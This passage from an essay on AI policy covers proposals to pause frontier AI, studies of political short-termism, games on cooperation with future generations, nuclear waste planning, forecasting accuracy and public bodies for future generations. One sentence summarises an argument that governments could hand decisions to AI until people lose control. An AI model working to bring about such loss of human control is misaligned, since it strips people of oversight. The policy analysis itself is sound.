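Others think slowing down is not enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a global treaty that bans advanced AI and research on better algorithms. A public statement in October 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. If safety research is far less productive than Gan assumes, a year's delay would achieve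 little, and only a much longer halt or a safer kind of AI could keep the risk low. A longer halt would need China's agreement, since the American lead allows a delay of only about a year.

Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises the position of those who oppose any slowdown. They argue that real systems have already disproved the premises of the doomsday case, and that a pause would add to the danger because people learn to defend against misuse by working with the technology. The first claim is hard to maintain after the July break-in. The second is a good argument against halting all work with advanced models, but not against Amodei's version of pacing, under which companies keep training and studying models and customers keep using them.

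### What a delay of a few weeks can achieve

Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of how much the delays under discussion would reduce risk. Suppose a government persuades every leading company to pause when AI can fully automate programming, and they later resume development at the same speed as before. The total risk of catastrophe is 75% without a pause, and the table shows what it would be with one, for different uses of the computing power. These figures rely on Gan's assumed productivity.

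| Length of pause | All computing power serves customers | Research capacity stands idle, safety work continues | Research capacity moves to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 71% | 66% | 55% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% | 15% |

Anthropic's six-week delay falls short of even the first row, because its rivals have not joined it and AI has not fully automated programming. If all its rivals joined, how the companies used the time would matter about as much as how long they waited. Three months of intensive safety research would reduce the risk slightly more than a year in which the companies only served customers.

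## Whether existing institutions can plan that far ahead

A pause in AI development costs money now, and most of the people it would protect cannot vote for it. Governments have sometimes paid to protect future generations. Finland, for example, has spent more than 40 years preparing to bury nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for about 100,000 years. More often, governments put long-term problems off. The evidence suggests that distrust and poor coordination contribute to this at least as much as voters' selfishness does.

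### Why governments put off long-term problems

*Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013) lists four common explanations for political short-termism: elections come every few years, voters care most about immediate concerns, powerful groups have short-term interests, and people who do not exist yet have no political power. Other political scientists add that a government that asks people to make sacrifices now cannot guarantee that its successors will deliver the benefits. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) compares such explanations with the results of 57 studies, many of them on climate policy, and finds that several hold only under certain conditions.

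The evidence on elections is mixed. Democracies pass significantly fewer climate laws in election years. But US House members are more likely to vote for environmental measures shortly before an election. This is true of both parties, and of members who take money from the oil and gas industry. Researchers found no sign that an approaching election discouraged Canadian local politicians from spending on infrastructure.

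Voters are also less impatient than is usually assumed. In a British survey experiment, most people gave future generations at least as much weight as their own when judging policies. In Germany, however, most people wanted their government to put present needs first, and Finns would accept waiting five to ten years for benefits but were much less keen to wait 20 to 30. In an American experiment on pension reform, distrust of government and doubts about whether a complicated policy would work put people off more than the delay itself.

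Even perfectly patient voters can reject a good policy if they don't trust future governments to carry it out. Suppose a tax of 100 today would pay for benefits worth 300 in 20 years, and five governments will hold office over that time. If each has a 20% chance of spending the money on something else, the probability that the benefits arrive is 0.8^5, or 33%, so their expected value is only 98, less than the tax. If the chance is 10%, the expected value is 177. In another American experiment that Ogami describes, people supported a tax increase more strongly when the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money.

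Organised groups can block a policy that most voters would accept. American legislators are less likely to vote for carbon taxes if many of their constituents work in carbon-intensive industries, but generous unemployment benefits weaken this effect. Germany paid its coal regions and companies large sums to agree to a phase-out by 2038. The absence of future people is the hardest explanation to test, because they have no vote in any country and so there is no case to compare against.

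### When governments do invest in the long term

Alan Jacobs studied how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States handled pensions over more than a century. In Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the question is when elected governments impose costs now for the sake of larger benefits later. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the answer as three conditions:

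- The politicians in power are reasonably safe from losing the next election over the policy.
- Political leaders broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail.
- The organised groups that would bear the costs find the investment acceptable compared with their alternatives.

The last condition depends on whether a group can shift the cost to others. According to Ogami's account of Jacobs's work, a group tends to accept a costly reform if its own members will gain in the long run and rival groups are strong enough to refuse to pay for it. If the rivals are weak, the group opposes the reform and tries to shift the cost to them.

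Canada's pension reform of the late 1990s illustrates these conditions. Actuaries had warned that the scheme would run short of money when the post-war generation retired. The federal government faced a divided opposition and needed the consent of most provinces, so leaders of several parties had to agree. Contributions rose from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003, and an independent board invested the surplus. Workers and employers paid more toward pensions that many workers would not draw for a long time.

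In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, Jared Finnegan looked for similar patterns in climate policy across rich democracies. Proportional voting systems make politicians' seats safer, and regular bargaining between industry and the state lets governments compensate those who lose from a policy. Countries with both did more than would be expected from either feature alone. But politicians sometimes support long-term policies even when their seats are at risk. Some Republicans in the US House vote for more environmental measures at election time if they won their last race narrowly, and many Swedish local politicians still favour long-term investment when electoral competition is tough.

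Slowing down frontier AI meets the first two conditions poorly. A government that slows the technology can expect opponents to blame it for lost growth, and informed people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The third condition looks better than one might expect. In 2026 several heads of AI companies asked for limits on their own industry, which fits Jacobs's theory if they expect to gain from a safer industry and cannot by themselves make their competitors slow down. They would presumably resist limits that applied to only some of them.

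### Voters reward relief and ignore prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how voters respond when a government prepares for disasters. They matched federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. To separate the effect of spending from lasting differences between counties, they compared each county with itself over time. They also allowed for national swings.

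The president's party gained votes where the federal government had paid for disaster relief, but on average it gained none from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning. The government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more money for relief, but not more for preparedness.

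Healy and Malhotra then estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage within four years. They assumed that the benefits continue but shrink, because defences wear out by 6% a year and money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The benefits in each four-year cycle are therefore worth about a third less than in the one before, and they total about $15 for each dollar spent.

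The margin of error on the 0.105% puts the four-year return anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figures are also averages over projects that governments chose to fund, so an additional project would probably return less. But even the low end of the range would make the spending a good investment, and voters did not reward it.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular household, while a levee protects everyone. Nobody sees the flood that the levee prevented, and if one comes, the president who paid for the levee may have left office long ago. All of this applies to AI safety, where a regulator who blocks the release of a dangerous model will find it very hard to prove that anything would have gone wrong. The American data suggest that a government could gain support by making preparation visible. In a survey of American local politicians,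 news about infrastructure failures increased their support for raising fees to pay for repairs, at least among those who had faced an opponent at their last election.

### Experiments with future generations

Laboratory games let researchers change the rules and see whether people leave something for those who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put people in groups of five, called generations. Each group received a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

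In an experiment by Hauser and colleagues, 68% of people took no more than their fair share of ten units from a common pool when they chose individually. But of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only four survived to reach it, and none reached the fourth. In most groups, a minority depleted the pool by taking too much. When each group voted instead, and everyone took the median (middle) of the five proposed amounts, all 20 pools survived through every generation.

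Voting protects the pool better mostly because it takes more heavy users to exhaust it. If cooperators take 10 and the others take 20, one heavy user exhausts the pool under free choice, but it takes three to win a vote. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share of cooperators rose to 88%. The table shows the chance that a pool survives for groups whose members are chosen at random.

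| Rule and share of cooperators | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, 68% | 15% | practically 0 |
| Free choice, 88% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Binding vote, 68% | 81% | 12% |
| Binding vote, 88% | 99% | 87% |

Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In another version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations from these choices, and 1.5% of pools survived, compared with 84% under full voting.

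In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) tested whether people neglect the future or distrust each other. In their game, 137 people in France each decided alone how much a whole generation would take from a pool, while 123 others played in groups of three and could not talk to each other. Of those deciding alone, 97.8% left enough for the next generation. In the groups, 69.9% of people took no more than their share. The researchers calculate that a pool would last 4.7 of the game's five generations with single decision-makers and 1.7 with groups. Most people were willing to make the sacrifice but feared that others would waste it. Employees of the AI companies described their own situation the same way in July 2026.

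Real dangers rarely have a known threshold. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some of their 415 online participants only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still sustained most pools. They also note, citing one earlier study, that cooperation can fall when elected representatives make the decisions. This is a serious qualification because parliaments, not referendums, decide most AI policy.

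### Speaking for people not yet born

A Japanese research programme called Future Design tries to change what people want instead of how they vote. In its first experiment, reported in *Negotiating with the Future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues put 180 students in groups of three. The first group in each sequence chose whether to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced what later groups could get by 900 yen, while the smaller, sustainable option left them as well off. In some sequences, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come. Of the 35 groups with such a spokesperson, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the 25 groups without one.

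The difference is large, but there were only 60 groups, and groups could see what earlier ones in their sequence had chosen. The experimenters had also told one person in three which side to argue for, so part of the result may be due to people following instructions.

In *Future design*, Saijo (2025), who founded the programme, reviews later work and reports failures as well as successes. In Dhaka, including a spokesperson for future generations made no difference. Researchers then asked every participant to choose first as a member of the next generation and then as themselves, and the share of groups choosing the sustainable option rose from about 30% to more than 80%. In Nepal, recording people's reasons for later generations to read raised sustainable choices from 64% to 85%. Giving parents extra votes for their children did not work in the laboratory. The Japanese town of Yahaba has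 used the method since 2015, and residents who took part proposed higher water charges, which the town later adopted. Yahaba has not been compared with a similar town that did not use the method, so nobody can say how much the exercise contributed.

Empathy for future people does not reliably lead people to help them. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) sent some of 1,654 American parents a letter that AI had written in the voice of a person from the future, sometimes their own child. The letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. *When money is not enough* (2026), however, reports two experiments with more than 2,200 people, in which participants behaved more sustainably when they knew that a later generation depended on them. Moderate payments helped only when participants also had that knowledge.

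Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, found that people widely favour binding later generations to keep cooperating, even at a cost to themselves. This helps in a game with one known resource, but in AI policy the same impulse could lead one generation to lock in rules that later ones have good reason to change.

The games leave out much of what makes AI difficult. Players risked small sums, knew that holding back would work, and had no rivals outside the group. A national vote on AI resembles the version of Hauser's game in which two members ignored the result, because companies in other countries can carry on developing it. The experiments therefore support a binding agreement that covers every leading developer, but they give little reason to expect countries to reach one.

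### Planning for nuclear waste

Governments have had to plan further ahead for spent nuclear fuel than for almost anything else. In 1983 Finland's government set a timetable for the industry to choose a burial site by 2000 and begin burying fuel around 2020. The reactor owners paid into a state fund to cover the cost, and a 1987 law gave every municipality a veto over hosting the site. In 1994 parliament banned exports of nuclear waste, so the owners could no longer send it to Russia.

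Posiva, the owners' joint company, studied four municipalities and chose Eurajoki, which already had reactors. The local council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, the government approved the site that December, and parliament confirmed it in 2001 by 159 to 3. The repository, Onkalo, is a network of tunnels more than 400 metres down in bedrock nearly two billion years old. Copper canisters surrounded by clay will hold the fuel. Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021 and began a trial run without real waste in 2024, a few years behind the schedule set four decades earlier.

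The United States started at almost the same time. A 1982 act required the federal government to begin taking nuclear waste in 1998 and promised a fair search for two sites, one expected to be in the east. In 1986 the government suspended the eastern search, and in 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations and little influence in Washington. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto, and the state fought the project in court. Harry Reid of Nevada was leading the Senate by the time the government applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the project soon afterwards. The project had cost about $15 billion, mostly from a fee that electricity customers paid on nuclear power. Taxpayers have since paid power companies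 more than $10 billion because the government never collected their waste.

The need to plan far ahead did not stop the nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The Environmental Protection Agency at first required safety for 10,000 years, but a court threw out this limit in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised looking ahead to the time of greatest danger, which could be hundreds of thousands of years away. In 2008 the agency extended the standard to a million years. Nobody nearby may receive more than 15 millirem of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years, or more than 100 millirem a year after that. The second limit is about a third of what an American gets from natural sources. The nuclear regulator's staff later concluded that the design would meet the standard, although the government still lacked the necessary land and water rights.

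Jacobs's conditions explain the contrast fairly well. In Finland, the parties agreed on the goal, the groups that had to pay could not shift the waste abroad, and the host community could refuse. In the United States, Congress shifted the burden onto the weakest opponent, which later became strong enough to stop the project. American institutions are capable of such work, since a repository for military waste opened in New Mexico in 1999 with strong support from Carlsbad, the nearest town. Finland also had advantages that others cannot copy, including stable rock, little waste and a town used to reactors.

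These nuclear waste plans require less foresight than their time spans suggest. Radioactive decay follows known laws, and a sealed repository is meant to need no guards. Under the rules for Yucca Mountain, analysts had to vary the climate and geology over a million years but assume that people would go on living as residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley did, drinking two litres of local water a day. Regulators could ignore changes in society and technology because containment would depend mostly on the rock and the canisters. AI policymakers would have to predict those changes. Governments could also act slowly on nuclear waste because spent fuel can sit in pools and steel casks for decades, so America's failure to open a permanent repository for it has been expensive but not catastrophic.

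### How far ahead forecasters can see

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock assessed political forecasts by 284 experts. Most did no better than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue, and their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts on two subjects that rarely change and so should be easier to predict: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997 and looked 5, 10 and up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some questions. Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons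 because a weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that take years to build. But when change is rare, a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right while missing the changes a government most needs to know about.

Advanced AI is developing quickly, and forecasters have mostly underestimated its progress on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 13% correct answers by mid-2022, and the best model reached 50%. But AI improved more slowly than they expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

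The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 with 169 people. Just over half were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI and other global risks. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. For the result AI achieved on a mathematics benchmark, the two groups had given chances of 9.3% and 21.4%, respectively.

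Three years of results did not settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were closer to right about the danger of AI. The typical superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical AI expert put it at 3%. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people who had done well were about as worried about extinction as those who had done badly.

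Expert surveys are unstable too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. When they asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but they are similar enough that the 69-year gap reflects how people answer surveys more than how AI will develop.

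Predicting what AI can do is also easier than predicting what it will change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Software became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but the number of radiologists working in the United States kept growing. A ministry would be unwise to base a policy on any single date for advanced AI. It can rely more on forecasts a few months ahead, and on policies that would still make sense if progress came much sooner or later than expected.

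### Long effects and fast decisions

The consequences of a government's AI decisions outlast its term in office, and its procedures are too slow for making those decisions in time. In the earlier example of a cabinet that handed over its tax and welfare offices, the choice of who could amend the AI system's instructions mattered for 167 years on average, or more than 40 four-year parliaments. Yet the supplier might offer a much more capable system before the first parliament had finished debating the terms.

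The European Union's AI Act shows how slow ordinary lawmaking is. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, without separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. The act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, 52 months after the proposal. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of pacing, it grows about 400-fold over those 52 months.

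Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives an account from the industry's side that closely matches the Collingridge dilemma. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed laws could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, which would give governments better evidence to act on later. Its preference for light rules in those years also suited its business. Amodei now wants binding rules and thinks even policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. But he accepts that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they hold dangerous powers.

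Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments absorbed by visible crises would hand over decisions to AI until people could no longer regain control of them. The argument rests on a simulation that uses no real data.

Legislatures can act quickly once damage is visible. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within 16 days of the World Health Organization declaring Covid-19 a pandemic. This follows the pattern Healy and Malhotra found of generous help after a disaster and little spending before it. That pattern works tolerably well for harms a country can survive and repair.

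A law passed in response to an irreversible harm would come too late to prevent it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a company takes some step with AI that nobody can undo. If a law takes 40 months to pass and come into force, there is a 55% chance that the company takes the step first. If a regulator already had the power to intervene within three months, the chance would be 6%. But Parliament would have to grant that power before any damage had occurred, when voters are least likely to reward it for acting.

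## How to set up public bodies that represent future generations

Politicians need someone to argue for giving a regulator new powers before any damage has occurred, but most of the people who would benefit have not been born. A future-generations body is a public office, committee or court set up to represent them. Countries have tried such bodies since the 1990s. Some only write reports, while others could delay a law or take a polluter to court. The two bodies that could obstruct the most both lost that power within about six years of starting work.

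### Four bodies and what became of them

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. The commission's guide to its powers, still online as Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), includes the text of the law. Parliamentary officials had to send the commissioner every bill, and he could give an opinion on any that might significantly affect future generations. A summary of the opinion went to all members with the bill. Committee chairs had to schedule their debates to give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare.

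The scheduling rule mattered more than the opinions. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls delay perhaps the commission's most significant power. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, explains that the commissioner claimed his preparation time even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a fixed date. The committee then had to bargain with him or miss the deadline, which amounted to an informal veto.

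Israel's only commissioner for future generations, Shlomo Shoham, sat on the committee that drew up a compulsory pension law and worked on bills to protect the Mediterranean coast. His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission a year later. Krajnyák attributes this to the commission's high cost and the fear that it had gained too much authority over parliament's work. The *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), by Lasky, Raz and colleagues, proposed a new commission.

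Hungary's ombudsman began as a campaign by the civic group Védegylet, which in 2000 put forward a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of the country's Constitutional Court. Few politicians were interested, so the group ran a shadow ombudsman that took up cases and published annual reports. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) describes two failed attempts in parliament before members approved the office almost unanimously in 2007, when Sólyom was President of Hungary. In May 2008 they elected Sándor Fülöp for six years by a two-thirds majority.

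Fülöp had a staff of about 40 and full access to government records. He could tell a polluter to stop and, if that failed, ask a court to forbid the pollution. He could also challenge laws before the Constitutional Court. Krajnyák reports that he seldom used his powers against polluters, partly because this would have meant doing the environmental authorities' work for them. According to CONVERGE, a sustainability research project, the office carried out many investigations but had limited influence on legislation.

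In January 2012 a new constitutional system merged three of Hungary's four independent ombudsmen into one office and replaced the fourth, for data protection, with a separate authority. Fülöp became a deputy commissioner with a staff of four. He had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the merger. His case passed to the head of the merged office, who did not pursue it, and the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned the same year, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page on the website of the merged office (AJBH).

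The deputy can no longer sue polluters and can reach the Constitutional Court only through the commissioner, but still has some influence. In 2017 the court relied on a joint submission from the deputy and the commissioner when it ruled against selling protected land without safeguards. In 2018 it struck down a rule that allowed unlimited drilling of wells, in a case where the President had used the deputy's arguments. Debisso and Szabó see advantages in the merged form, because questions such as access to drinking water concern living people as well as future ones. Szabó was the deputy from 2012 to 2016. The post's legal basis may soon change, since Haász (2026), in *Sulyok Tamás eltakarítása, kevesebb kétharmados törvény, 12 éves képviselői ciklus*, reported in July that work on a new constitution would begin in the autumn.

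Finland's parliament took a milder approach when it set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. The 17 members are MPs, usually senior ones. They respond to the government's reports on the long-term outlook, advise other committees and study new technology. The committee cannot block anything, and it has lasted for more than 30 years. Its main effect may be on what its members learn and take into their later jobs, which is very hard to trace.

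The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires ministers, councils, health boards and other bodies across the Welsh public sector to pursue seven goals, such as a healthier and a more resilient Wales, and to consider long-term effects as they do so. A commissioner advises them and can review their work. A body that rejects one of the commissioner's recommendations must publish its reasons. The Auditor General examines how the bodies apply the act.

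In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first future generations commissioner for Wales, had argued against it. The first minister cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her argument contributed. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Well-being of Future Generations Act to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general for individuals to enforce.

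Ten years after the act passed, the Auditor General reported that it was making a difference but had not brought about the system-wide change intended. The commissioner's review that year called for protected spending on prevention. Such audits can establish whether public bodies follow the act, but not what they would have done without it. Comparing them with similar councils in England would be more informative.

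| Body | Main powers | Examples of its work | Evidence of effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Opinions on bills, time to prepare them, information from public bodies | Compulsory pensions, coastal protection | Individual cases; strong bargaining position | Abolished after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Investigations, lawsuits against polluters, challenges to laws | Many environmental cases | Individual cases; limited influence on legislation | A deputy in a general office since 2012 |
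| Finland's committee | Reports and advice to parliament | Replies to the government on the long-term outlook | Hard to trace | Still at work after more than 30 years |
| Wales's commissioner | Advice, reviews, recommendations that need a reply | Case against a motorway | Audits find some change, less than intended | Still at work |

### What the two closures can show

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill conclude from the experience of Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. They therefore recommend starting with weaker bodies.

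Past cases give this some support. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General described eight national institutions that served future generations or once had. Besides the four countries above, they were in Canada, Germany, New Zealand and Norway. Only the Israeli and Hungarian bodies could delay bills or sue polluters, and only those two were abolished or lost their independence. (Wales replaced its earlier commissioner in 2015 with one whose powers are set by statute.) If two of the eight had failed at random, the chance of it being those two would have been one in 28.

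But that figure depends on which bodies one counts. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the British government abolished its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011, although both bodies only gave advice. With these included, four of ten bodies failed, and four bodies picked at random would include both of the strong ones 13% of the time. The two additions make the pattern much less impressive. Anyone who already knows which bodies closed can also easily come to see those as the strong ones.

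The causes also differed. The Knesset seems to have closed its commission partly because the commission obstructed members. Obstruction explains much less in Hungary, because the government reorganised all its ombudsmen at once and Fülöp had hardly used his power to sue. The same reorganisation cut short the data-protection ombudsman's term, which the EU's highest court ruled illegal in 2014 because EU law protects the independence of data-protection authorities. No outside law protected Fülöp's office. His election by two-thirds of parliament did not protect it either, because by 2010 the governing alliance held two-thirds of the seats by itself.

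There is one fairly clear case of a parliament removing a body that obstructed it. That is enough to take the danger seriously, but not to conclude that strong bodies always fail.

A short-lived body may also be worth setting up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong body prevents three bad decisions a year but has a 20% chance of being closed at the end of each year, while a weak body prevents one every five years and has a 1% chance. On average, the strong body lasts five years and prevents 15 bad decisions, and the weak one lasts 100 years and prevents 20. But over the first ten years, the strong body prevents about 13 and the weak one about two. A country concerned with groundwater might sensibly prefer the weak body. If Irving is right that the next two to ten years will decide how AI turns out, a country concerned with AI should prefer the strong one.

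### Advice, delay, veto or the right to sue

An advisory body costs little and takes no power away from elected politicians, which helps it win support from every party. But politicians can ignore its advice. The Welsh rule that public bodies must explain why they reject advice is an easy improvement, because ministers then have to defend their reasons in public.

The power to delay decisions gives people time to investigate irreversible steps, but each delay has a cost. Suppose a guardian holds up 20 decisions a year for three months each, and each delay costs $10 million. To be worthwhile, the reviews must prevent more than $200 million of harm a year. If the guardian could identify the five riskiest decisions and delay only those, the reviews would need to prevent more than $50 million.

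Israel's law set no firm limit on the delay. A parliament could let a guardian delay each decision once, for up to 90 days, and let members end the delay early by a recorded vote. It could also exempt bills with a legal deadline, although governments might then invent deadlines to escape review.

A veto offers the firmest protection against a harmful law, but it preserves whatever would happen without a new law. If parliament must approve a dam, a veto keeps the valley as it is. But companies don't need parliament's approval to train a stronger AI model, so a guardian who vetoed a law to slow AI development would leave them free to continue. A veto over legislation is therefore a poor tool for slowing AI down, and might do more to block safety rules than dangerous systems. A guardian who wanted to slow AI down would need power over particular steps, such as releasing a model's weights or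 giving an AI system control of a public service.

The right to sue leaves the final decision to a judge, which makes it harder for guardians to impose their own preferences. The right works only if the law contains a duty precise enough for a court to apply, as the Welsh school case shows. Courts are also slow. At the rate in Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power would grow 16-fold during a two-year lawsuit, so guardians would need to be able to get a temporary order within days.

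### Appointment, budget, subject matter and secrets

The Speaker of the Knesset appointed Israel's commissioner from a shortlist drawn up by three Knesset members and three academics. Each candidate needed at least four of their six votes and could not have been active in a political party in the previous two years. These rules made a purely partisan choice difficult, but the Speaker could reappoint a commissioner after the five-year term, which gave anyone who wanted to stay a reason to avoid upsetting the Knesset. A single, longer term removes that incentive but keeps a poor appointee in office for longer.

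A board's size and the length of its members' terms affect whether one government can appoint a majority. If a board has seven members on seven-year terms and one leaves each year, a government in office for four years appoints four of the seven, a majority. With nine members on nine-year terms, it would appoint four of nine, one short of a majority. The drawback is that larger boards cost more and decide more slowly.

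A hostile government can also weaken a body by cutting its funding. The Hungarian merger cut the ombudsman's staff by nine-tenths but kept a post with nearly the same purpose. Israel's commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, which made its funding visible but also easy to target. Parliament could fix the budget for several years at a time, though this would also protect a guardian who did bad work. Finland's arrangement is cheap because its members are already paid as MPs.

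Since almost any law may affect future generations, a guardian with an unlimited remit must choose which laws to leave alone. Debisso and Szabó report that the Hungarian office had to narrow its own field for this reason. Israel's law listed 12 fields, including science and technology, and let a committee add others. An office confined to the environment could build expertise but might have no authority over AI. A remit limited to irreversible decisions would cover AI and still be manageable, because most laws are easy to repeal.

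A guardian also needs information that others would like to keep secret. Israel's commissioner could demand documents from any organisation that the state auditor inspected. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over any harmless parts. These rules would not cover most of the important information about frontier AI, because private companies hold it. A guardian for AI would need access like that of the outside evaluators Amodei proposes to place inside companies.

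A guardian with such access might know that a model was dangerous and be unable to tell the public why. If staff needed security clearance, the government could keep out people it disliked. The guardian could publish a conclusion and show the evidence to a few members of parliament in private, but voters would have to take the conclusion on trust.

### The United Nations and the European Union

Malta proposed an international guardian for future generations in 1992, during preparations for the Rio conference. The UN Secretary-General suggested a high commissioner in 2013, and Krajnyák found that governments had still not created one ten years later. At a summit in September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations together with a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration, which is not legally binding, takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a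 special envoy. Governments will review their progress in 2028.

The EU endorsed the declaration and later published its own *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (European Commission, 2026) on 5 March 2026. In a press release, the European Commission (2026) traced the strategy to a promise by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, that today's decisions would "do no harm to future generations". The strategy includes plans for an index of fairness between generations, foresight training for officials and a progress report in early 2028. The Commission will also keep checking how its main proposals affect young people.

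The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) welcomes much of this but points out that the strategy creates no legal obligations. The Commission left out the independent two-chamber council that a citizens' panel it consulted had wanted. The foundation, which campaigns for such bodies, also notes that the foresight and impact assessments the EU already had were of limited influence on decisions.

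Much of the strategy concerns housing, jobs, pensions and loneliness, which affect people who are already alive. Fairness between young and old is a reasonable aim, but young people can speak for themselves and will soon vote. Their interests can also differ from those of future generations. A 20-year-old might gain from an AI boom that left people in 2200 worse off, so checking how a policy affects the young could easily miss the harm.

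### What these bodies have done about advanced AI

Public bodies that represent future generations have done little that could change how anyone develops advanced AI. Israel's commission and Hungary's independent office were gone before advanced AI became a political issue. Finland's committee has studied AI among other emerging technologies, and in 2021 its members questioned two characters that ran on GPT-3, an early language model. The exercise may have taught MPs something about AI, but it placed no limits on the technology. The Welsh commissioner can advise a council on how to use AI but has no authority over the companies that make it.

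The EU strategy lists AI among the forces reshaping education, work and democratic participation. The Commission has asked its advisory group on ethics for recommendations on AI and digital public goods. It is also supporting an AI tool that would help officials analyse the future effects of policies.

The UN has gone further on AI outside its work on future generations. At the 2024 summit, governments also agreed a Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 the General Assembly built on it by setting up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence but cannot restrict developers, and none of the bodies described here has the power to stop a company from training or releasing a frontier model.

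### John and MacAskill's proposals

John and MacAskill propose four reforms to make governments look further ahead. They present the fourth as a distant aspiration, but the other three could start now.

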